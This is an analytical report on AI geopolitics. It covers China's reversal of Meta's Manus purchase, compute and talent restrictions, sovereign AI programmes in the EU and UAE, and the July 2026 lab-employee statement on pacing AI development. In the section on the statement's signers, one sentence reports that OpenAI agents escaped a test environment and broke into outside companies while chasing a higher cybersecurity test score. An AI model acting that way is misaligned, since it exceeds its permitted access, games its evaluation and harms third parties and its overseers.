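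Ordinary self-interest explains most of this split. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines that can run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that cheap alternatives undercut. All three signatories own shares in Anthropic but still disagree with it. Treating each company as a single actor therefore works reasonably well here, but treating "the American labs" as one side does not.

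### The sale of Manus and its reversal

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as programming and market research. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version, and in 2025 the firm moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Crellin (2026) writes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the move got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on taking technology and capital abroad.

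The American government was the first to ask whether Manus was Chinese. In spring 2025 the venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and the Treasury asked whether new rules on investment in Chinese AI applied. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that Benchmark's lawyers had concluded the rules did not apply, because the parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands and Manus built on other models, including Claude, instead of training its own.

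Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, and promised that no Chinese ownership would remain. Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* separates what the parties and officials have confirmed from what only the press has reported.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Manus says it is joining Meta | Company announcement |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will assess the deal | Official statement |
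| March | China bars two co-founders from leaving the country | Press reports |
| 27 April | China prohibits the purchase and orders the parties to undo it | Official decision |
| June | Meta cuts its operational and data ties with Manus | Press reports |
| 11 August | Manus tells users that it is separating from Meta | Company notice |
| 1 September | Manus resumes independent operation under its founders | Company announcement |

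China's order was one line long and gave no reasons. It referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a Singapore company, and Chambers infers that officials treated the product, the team and its Chinese origins as one thing, wherever the owner was registered. Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" and allows no appeal against a security decision. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, infers that officials wanted to keep the technology, data and engineers from strengthening an American rival, though officials have not published their motives.

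Meta said that its purchase of Manus "complied fully with applicable law". A White House spokesperson promised to defend American technology against "undue foreign interference", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China blocks Meta's AI startup deal* (2026). The White House was treating China's claim to Manus as foreign interference a year after the Treasury had asked whether the company was too closely tied to China for Americans to invest in.

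Meta still gave way. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) cites a person close to Manus as saying that its earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, bought it back for $2 billion. Press estimates of Meta's original price range from $2 billion to $3 billion, so Meta may have lost little money. It also had other business to protect, since Chinese advertisers supplied about a tenth of its revenue in 2024.

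China behaved much like a single actor once it began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus. The planning agency, the commerce ministry and the antitrust regulator all examined the deal, and The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports no dispute among them. But a far-sighted state that wanted to keep the technology would have acted when the Manus team moved in mid-2025, rather than after Meta had started using the startup's product.

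The order came less than a month before President Trump was due in Beijing, so China may have wanted something to trade. A person briefed on official thinking told the Financial Times that, because a completed deal is hard to undo, the order was mainly meant to warn against similar deals and to gain leverage before the summit. If leverage had been the main aim, China could have dropped the matter after the visit. Meta instead cut its ties with the company in June, which suggests that China wanted the company back or wanted to show founders that it would insist on compliance.

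Manus's ties to Singapore and the Cayman Islands did not put it beyond China's reach, and its founders were reportedly in China when officials stopped them from leaving. An analyst could add Manus, Meta and the investors as players, but would still have to decide whether Manus belonged to the Chinese side, which the parties themselves disputed.

### Tighter limits on people and access

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In April 2026, officials were reportedly telling AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, not to take American investment without approval, according to Thubron in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*.

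American policy has been less consistent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but in August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students could come. Sheehan and Zhuang describe delayed visas and searches of researchers' devices in earlier years. They cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the government had racially profiled them. Daily flights between the two countries were still below 30 per cent of their pre-pandemic level in December 2025.

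Limits on access to machines and models now seem to affect the labs more directly. Moonshot rents much of its computing abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases, usually six months, could grow to a year or more if the new American rental rule cut off that supply completely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that measures against distillation mainly slow interim releases, because developers use other models' answers to refine a model after its basic training. Flagships need enormous basic training runs, so losing rented computing affects them more.

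These are forecasts from people inside or close to the industry, and the rule is only weeks old. Z.AI and DeepSeek are also working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

The evidence of closure is therefore stronger for money, machines and access to the best models than for researchers already in America, most of whom have stayed. Personal ties could weaken later if fewer Chinese students work in American labs. Governments can also divide colleagues in the same building, as the June order did by barring Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's newest models.

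### Whether ties slow a race or speed it up

Ties between labs spread techniques, which changes what a leader gains by racing. In a simple example, an American leader advances by *v* units of capability a year. Each year, a Chinese follower gains *u* units from its own research, plus a fraction *λ* of the gap by copying. The gap settles at (*v* − *u*)/*λ*. With *v* = 3, *u* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the gap settles at 4 units, and the follower then matches the leader's 3 units a year, with 1 from its own research and 2 from copying.

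If the leader slows to 2 units a year, the follower eventually slows to 2 as well, and the gap halves to 2 units. This supports Arbel and Tokson's argument that racing ahead can speed up a rival. But the leader can't slow the follower below *u*, and the growth of research in China has probably raised *u* a good deal since 2019.

If blocking distillation halves *λ*, the follower at first slows from 3 units a year to 2. The gap then widens towards 8 units, which leaves more to copy, so the follower gradually returns to 3 units a year. On these assumptions, safeguards would give the leader a larger lead without permanently slowing the race. A follower that can't afford the computing to use what it learns would do worse.

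Shared training and friendships might also change what people are willing to do. A second Yao Shunyu, a physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China were about 40 per cent of the reason. Labs that want to employ such people have to consider how they talk about China. Graylin attributes DeepSeek's open releases partly to a wish to attract researchers, so what researchers want can influence what a company publishes. But the releases also spread techniques faster, and Yao's move took expertise from one leading lab to another.

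There is no well-documented case of an American or Chinese lab delaying a powerful model because its researchers had studied or worked with people on the other side. Such ties could still help with joint safety work, since colleagues who trust each other may agree on tests more easily. Showing that they had made the race less intense would require evidence from inside a lab, such as managers postponing a release after talking to former colleagues abroad, even though the lab had a commercial interest in going ahead.

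## Sovereign AI programmes and their dependence on foreign suppliers

The June 2026 order that kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from its newest models also cut off customers in allied countries. Nolan's (2026) *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* reported a complaint by Al Carns, a British member of parliament, that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Governments that want to avoid such dependence often call their aim AI sovereignty. A closed, self-interested state would own the chips, data centres and models it needed. The European Union (EU) and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have large sovereignty programmes, but both rely on American companies for the most advanced parts.

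### Four meanings of AI sovereignty

Späth uses the strictest definition of sovereignty, autonomous control over every layer of AI supply. By this definition, only the United States and China have a realistic chance of sovereignty, however much other states spend. Other states can only choose between forms of what Späth calls "managed dependency".

EU institutions use looser definitions. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* describes technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to develop, control and scale its critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) quotes the Commission's research centre, whose definition adds that Europe should remain "open and connected to global networks". *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (Szczepanski,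 2026) found no definition of sovereignty in the law that the Commission proposed in June 2026.

Tran is more interested in whether a state that has committed to a technology can still switch to an alternative that is workable with its engineers, contracts and staff. Tran also cites Daniel Mügge's finding that EU debates give more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to citizens' control. Citizens may also want independence from their own state. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed ownership and control of their data since 1998, against the claims of the federal government.

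| Meaning | Test | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Could the state build and run AI without foreign suppliers? | Its models may be much weaker |
| Legal control | Is the service beyond the reach of foreign law? | It may have no substitute if the service fails |
| Freedom to switch | Could users move to another supplier in time? | One foreign government may have power over all the suppliers |
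| Citizens' control | Can the people affected challenge or stop a use of AI? | A foreign supplier may withdraw the model anyway |

### A model of nations competing for inputs

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, citing an Nvidia blog post. They use system dynamics, a method for mapping how quantities in a system raise or lower one another over time.

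The smallest unit in their model is a cabinet of AI servers, with the chips, electricity and water it needs. Cabinets fill data centres, whose combined capacity gives the national total, measured in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ calculations a second). By their figures, a cabinet with 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 1.28 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so one zettaFLOPS takes about 7,800 cabinets. The nation can use this capacity to train new AI models or run existing ones.

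In this model, growth creates shortages. More chips need more electricity and water. When demand exceeds capacity, the nation invests in new capacity, which arrives after a delay and allows growth to continue until the next shortage. If the investment comes too late, growth stops. The delays differ between inputs, so a country may have to leave some chips idle until it has the power to run them. The same loop applies to training data and skilled workers.

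A country can use foreign models, rent foreign data centres and recruit abroad, so its AI power levels off later than it would with domestic supplies alone. Rivalry, however, makes each side less secure. When an adversary's AI power grows, the country invests more, which gives the adversary a reason to do the same. Each side can also disrupt the other's inputs, by means ranging from drone attacks to trade restrictions.

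Clancy and Naugle propose two measures of sovereignty: the share of a nation's computing that comes from sovereign sources, and the sovereign share of the frontier models available to it in each generation. If a country runs 2 zettaFLOPS on its own machines and 8 on foreign ones, it scores 0.2 on the first measure. If the foreign supplier then cuts it off, its score rises to 1, although it has lost four-fifths of its computing. Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately, so anyone who looks at both numbers will notice the loss, but a minister whose only target is the sovereignty score might miss it.

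The model's one improvement on the race models is that it treats closedness as a quantity that can change. But it still treats the nation and its adversary as unitary actors, and foreign suppliers as merely a resource with no aims of their own. It is also only a diagram so far, without estimated values, so it can't show whether a government should spend its next billion on chips or power stations.

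### How much independence to buy

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. In their model, a government divides a budget between data, compute, models and norms (including local languages and values). Because spending on each has diminishing returns, the government should divide the budget so that the last euro spent on each adds the same amount to sovereignty.

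The government also chooses how open to be, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (fully networked). If *O* is openness, its benefit is *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grows ever more slowly, and its cost is *pO*, where *p* is the danger of exposure. Let *α* be the weight on sovereignty and *λ* the government's sensitivity to risk. The best level of openness, if it lies between 0 and 1, is:

*O* = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*

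For example, with *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4, *λ* = 1 and *p* = 0.6, the best level is about 0.58. If a shutdown convinces the government that *p* is 0.9, the best level falls to about 0.31. A planner who learns that foreign suppliers are less reliable than expected should therefore use them less, but not necessarily stop.

A weakness of the model is that it treats openness and spending as separate choices. In the model, a government that fills a data centre with imported chips raises its compute score without raising its exposure, although imported chips are one of the main sources of a state's exposure. The model also assumes a single planner, whereas the ministry that pays for a data centre, the hospital that uses it and the company that runs it may weigh the risks differently.

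### Sovereignty as a product

Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments. Yew and colleagues argue that this lets sellers decide what sovereignty means. They use Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty to show that buyers want different things. A rule that keeps data inside the country concerns control of borders, while a model that works in the national language concerns freedom from outside influence. A seller can provide one kind of sovereignty and advertise it as full sovereignty.

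Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI deals with foreign suppliers to the concessions that Middle Eastern governments granted to American and British oil companies in the twentieth century. Those concessions gave the companies exclusive rights over land, which weakened the governments' control of their own territory. Yew and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies wanted a resource the host country already had, while AI companies offer technology it lacks. A state that wants to end an AI deal may therefore be in a worse position than the oil states were. Oil states that took over the wells still had the oil, but a state that took over an AI data centre would have ageing chips and no right to the next model.

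Such products can still be worth buying. A domestic data centre brings construction work, electricity connections and some experience for local engineers, even if a foreign company owns the software. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology the seller transfers, which would help buyers distinguish a step towards independence from an ordinary lease.

### The European Union's four levels

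The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, nine days before the shutdown, is the EU's main attempt to define sovereignty in law. Three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The proposal would speed up permits for data centres, aiming to triple capacity in five to seven years, and would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels.

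Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out what each level requires. The expected shares of government data come from *Cloud*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de.

| Level | Main requirements | Can a US-controlled company qualify? | Share of government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes, if no foreign law makes it report unexploited security flaws | 70 per cent |
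| 2 | Operating staff in the EU as well; security certification | Yes, if it can keep the service running and protect it from foreign data demands, sanctions and trade controls | 20 per cent |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only if the Commission approves its home country | 9 per cent |
| 4 | EU ownership and effective control over all the software | No | About 1 per cent |

To approve a country for level 3, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that the country's government cannot compel cloud companies to disrupt a service. The June order makes that hard to conclude about the United States, because it forced Anthropic, an AI lab rather than a cloud company, to stop a service within hours.

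The levels also apply only to cloud services, not to AI models. A hospital could move its records to a level 4 cloud and still send questions to an American model that the US government can withdraw. The proposal's main measure for AI services is for public buyers to give some credit for European technology, probably at most 15 points out of 120.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), concludes that the proposed act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European suppliers. Nolan reports that Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the wider package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

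American companies think it goes too far. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* describes a study that puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's highest estimate. A trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for the study, so the total deserves caution. But 69 per cent of the cost, or about €79 billion, comes from redesigning and rewriting software. If that is roughly right, European organisations are much less free to leave their suppliers than their contracts suggest.

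### American clouds on European soil

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer "sovereign" clouds in Europe. Amazon's version stores customers' data only in the region and keeps the system separate from Amazon's other clouds. These measures protect customers against faults elsewhere in Amazon's network and make it harder for staff abroad to see their data, but they do not change who owns the company.

The CLOUD Act lets US law enforcement demand data from American companies even if the data are stored abroad. *Cloud* cites a University of Cologne legal opinion, written for Germany's interior ministry, which concludes that this includes data in EU data centres. TechRepublic's *EU Unveils 'Sovereignty Package' to Break Reliance on US, Chinese Tech* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, conceded that the law would make it extremely difficult for American companies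 to reach the highest levels.

A customer who encrypts data and keeps the keys can make a demand for the data nearly useless, but encryption doesn't help if the US government uses export controls to order the provider to stop the service. A European subsidiary with European staff might refuse to obey, but its American parent could then face penalties in the US. Level 2 tries to solve this by requiring protection against foreign trade controls, but nobody has yet tested such protection against a real order.

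In another arrangement, a European company sells a cloud that uses American technology. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* mentions that the French defence company Thales signed a deal with Google in May 2026 for a sovereign cloud in Germany, and that Telefónica signed a similar deal for Spain. If the European partner really runs the service, an American order could not switch it off directly. Washington could still stop Google from supplying updates, but the customer would have time to look for a replacement, which helps if one exists.

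### Why European companies still buy American

Some European companies are moving away from American suppliers, but not as widely as they would if the EU were a single actor that feared a cutoff. ITPro cites research by the analyst firm Gartner that a fifth of European workloads are shifting to local clouds. But Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put productivity and performance before sovereignty.

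This may be sensible for each company. Suppose a company saves €2 million a year by using an American model, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a cutoff that would cost the company €5 million and its customers €30 million. The company's own expected loss is €0.5 million a year, less than it saves, so it buys the American model. But the expected loss including its customers is €3.5 million a year, so a government that counted them would prefer that it didn't.

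Adding companies as players therefore explains why Europe's purchases don't match its speeches. It also suggests a remedy, making companies take account of the harm to others. The European Parliament's draft report on the proposed law, which its two lead negotiators presented in November, would partly do this. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that private companies in sectors such as energy and health would have to assess whether their critical activities need a level 2, 3 or 4 cloud. The negotiators also want accredited auditors and common standards to prevent "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

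### Stargate UAE

The UAE has less trouble than the EU in agreeing on a policy, and far more money per resident to spend on it. Singh and Sengupta mention its plan for an "AI-native" government by 2027, which would run on a sovereign cloud from Microsoft and the Emirati company Core42. Its largest project is Stargate UAE, a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. Under the plan they announced, the parties have these roles:

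| Role | Who has it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Host and builder | The UAE and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group | Withhold land, power or permits |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia, under US export licences | Stop new deliveries and support, or be ordered to |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle | Withdraw staff, software or models, or be ordered to |
| Regulator of the American companies | The US government | Refuse or revoke licences, or restrict foreigners' access to models |

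The UAE can therefore stop the campus, but it needs American consent to keep it running as planned. Chips already there would keep working for some time, and the UAE could run its own models, such as the Falcon series, on them. To do that, it would need control of the machines, which OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate.

The UAE has some bargaining power. If Washington shut the campus, OpenAI would lose computing capacity it badly needs, and other rich governments might hesitate to pay for American data centres. These potential losses make a cutoff less likely, but they would not give the UAE a substitute if it happened.

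Data centres also face the risk of military attack, which no contract covers. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026, causing regional outages. The following month Iran threatened to destroy the Stargate campus, which they value at $30 billion, but did not carry out the threat. A state that moves its computing onto its own territory gains legal authority over it but may also put it within range of an enemy's drones. For some services, a copy in a distant allied country could be safer than a sovereign data centre.

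The effect of the Stargate campus on the UAE's score in Clancy and Naugle's sovereignty measure also depends on how sovereign computing is defined. The campus would raise the score a great deal if the test is ownership of the site, but lower it if the test is who can keep the computers running in a dispute, because most of the computing it adds would then count as foreign.

### What allies said and what they changed

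European politicians reacted within days. mitk.am's *«Զարթոնքի կոչ»* (2026) reports that Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said Europe could not settle for being an open market that relied on technology designed and controlled elsewhere. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, called AI capability the central question for national defence, according to Nolan. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the shutdown further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

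These were statements. The table lists more concrete steps and changes of policy, most of them by the EU.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Type | Under way before the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | The Commission proposes its cloud law and a second Chips Act | Proposed law | Yes |
| First half of June | Canada publishes an AI strategy that promises stronger sovereignty | Policy | Yes |
| Late June | The EU joins Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains | Diplomacy | Probably, since France had been objecting |
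| 30 July | The Commission invites bids for very large AI data centres, with a target of €20 billion | Public and private money | Yes; announced in February 2025 |
| 16 September | Commission president Ursula von der Leyen says Europe need not build frontier AI to benefit most from it | Policy | The change of emphasis came later |
| 11 November | Parliament's negotiators propose extending the cloud rules to critical private services | Amendment to a proposed law | No |

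The details of Canada's strategy come from IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and those of the July call from Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). By November the EU's two main laws were still proposals. The June package's €422 billion total is also less certain than it appears, because its headline sums are mostly targets for money that the Commission hopes others will provide, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026).

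The shutdown therefore strengthened the case for existing plans, but there is little sign that it produced new ones. In June, many politicians demanded that Europe build its own leading models. In her September speech, von der Leyen instead called for Europe to have its own computing capacity and to train specialised models on its industrial data. This may be a good use of limited money, but it leaves Europe dependent on others for models like Fable 5.

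### The case for paying attention to states

Those who had warned about dependence on American AI were right in an important respect, because Anthropic's ties to investors, suppliers and customers in many countries did not protect its foreign users. The US government had authority over the company and decided who could use its product. When access returned in stages, American companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back first.

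The order excluded people by nationality rather than by the danger they posed. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* points out that it shut out a French or British specialist defending a power grid but did not cover an American cybercriminal. The order shows that close economic ties can make a state more powerful, as Farrell and Newman argue in their work on hubs. The web of AI suppliers is therefore not evidence that states no longer matter.

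Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fear has become excessive, because the order was a hasty response to a security problem and a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without damaging its most profitable companies. Reiners is probably right about the motive, since the reported terms of release required nothing of Europe. But a hospital that loses access to its model has the same problem whatever the reason. The motive matters more for what allies should do next. If Washington acted only from concern about security, it should be willing to promise trusted allies access once a problem is fixed.

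Reiners reports that guaranteed access to products controlled by the United States was the top request of Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration. He returned without even an informal assurance. France did obtain informal assurances that membership would not force the EU to copy American export controls for its own exports, such as ASML's machines.

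American policy also had competing aims. Pax Silica was meant to draw allies into an American-led AI supply chain, but the June order gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. A single actor could accept that effect in an emergency, but it would then have had good reason to reassure its allies. Instead, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, dismissed Europe's pursuit of sovereignty as backward.

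### Has anyone gained the freedom to switch?

Nolan mentions that the European Parliament replaced Google's search engine with the French engine Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public services off Microsoft. *Cloud* reports that in April 2026 the Commission hired four groups of mostly European companies to supply its own cloud services. All these decisions came before the shutdown. They show that governments can leave an American supplier when a tolerable alternative exists, as it does for search engines and ordinary cloud storage.

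The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to let customers switch to other providers, but the Commission admits that the Act does nothing to create more European providers.

The best AI models are harder to replace. Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, told the Science Media Center that Mistral, the leading French lab, had "fallen far behind" in two years. Open-weight models, which stay usable once downloaded, are a more practical substitute. Späth thinks they are good enough for most states' purposes because they have usually caught up with the leaders within months. But many of the strongest are Chinese, and Reiners expects Europeans to find them hard to resist. Europe could then become less exposed to Washington without relying more on its own suppliers. Matthias Hein, also in Tübingen, warns that companies may stop releasing open-weight models.

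Some Europeans would rather bargain for access than replace American models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers, so the promise would have to come from the US government. Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* proposes that countries with something the United States needs, such as ASML's machines or South Korean memory chips, negotiate together. The proposal depends on each country being willing to risk its own exports to restore another's access, which neither the Dutch nor the South Korean government has offered to do.

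By Tran's test, the EU has some freedom to switch suppliers for search, storage and routine AI, but very little for the most capable models. The UAE could fall back on weaker models if it kept control of enough chips, but Stargate doesn't give it that control. A drill would be better evidence of this freedom than any certificate. A hospital or ministry could turn off its American model for a week, carry on with its chosen substitute, and publish what stopped working. The requirements that Inside Global Tech lists for the EU's four levels do not include such a drill.

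## Rival labs' staff ask for a way to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand people who worked at American AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to prepare for slowing the labs down. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to back an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any lab to slow down yet.

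A profit-seeking lab may also want its rivals to slow down with it, so the statement alone can't show whether anyone cared about more than their own payoff. Better evidence comes from who signed, what they risked, and what their employers did next.

### Who signed

A week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic passed the petition around before its release and shared it with staff at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*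 reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

On the first day, akrolsmir saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total was 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and Willison gave it as 1,324 on 2 August. About 86 per cent of those 1,324 people had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests the organisers had found much of their support in advance.

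The table compares the number of signers with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn that evening. Andrew Trask compiled the figures, which appear in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
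| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

The Google row is the least reliable. Its total is far too small to cover all of Google, but the signers include people from other parts of the company, such as a security chief in its cloud business. The list akrolsmir saved also has 62 people from Meta and 18 from smaller labs and other companies. The day after the launch, thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing, but Le360 later listed it among the signers' employers. None of the companies Le360 names is Chinese.

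Many senior researchers and executives signed the statement, so it was hardly a revolt by junior staff against their employers. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and several Anthropic co-founders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. A recruiter, a content producer and someone who sells Claude to governments also signed.

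### What a list of volunteers leaves out

About 96 per cent of the employees in the table had not signed, and their reasons are unknown. Some may never have seen the statement. Others may have disagreed with it, thought it too weak or worried about their jobs. Signing rates could also have differed greatly between kinds of staff. If, for example, 2,000 of OpenAI's employees were researchers and 300 of its 350 signers were among them, then 15 per cent of the researchers would have signed, but only 0.6 per cent of everyone else.

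Comparing labs is just as risky. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, perhaps because they were more worried, or perhaps because their own chief executive's name was on the list.

Many people signed, but they also disagreed about how dangerous the current pace was and whether slowing down would help. In his post, thezvi praised the wording because it let people sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed soon. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that this same flexibility played down the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a public comment that the labs must slow down together "to survive". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred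 a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Only 70 people had left comments when akrolsmir copied the list, so their views may not be typical of the signers.

### What the companies and governments said

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a pause. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

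On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs must slow the growth of capabilities now and proposing three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

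The heads of rival labs replied quickly:

| Leader | Response to Amodei's essay | Commitment or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario" | Promised evaluators with similar access |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called it the "right path forward" | Linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Thought research was unlikely to slow, though labs could hold back new capabilities |

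NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down* (2026) reports Altman's promise, and Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) describes Hassabis's reply. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's qualification, which matters because a lab that keeps its best models private can still use them to build better ones.

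The US government did not want to slow down. Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). President Donald Trump also rejected the idea. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had given Chinese officials some reason for suspicion by supporting, in the same essay, keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

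On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signers agreed that companies building the most advanced models should have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord deals with auditing rather than the help with pacing that the signers of the July statement had asked for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*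 explains that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

### Earlier cooperation between rivals

Labs had cooperated on safety before, mostly in ways that did little to reduce their lead. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on safety practices and helped to create a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people who misuse them, and worrying new capabilities, but they did not promise to limit how fast they developed models. A warning about a flaw can protect every member without revealing how anyone trains a model.

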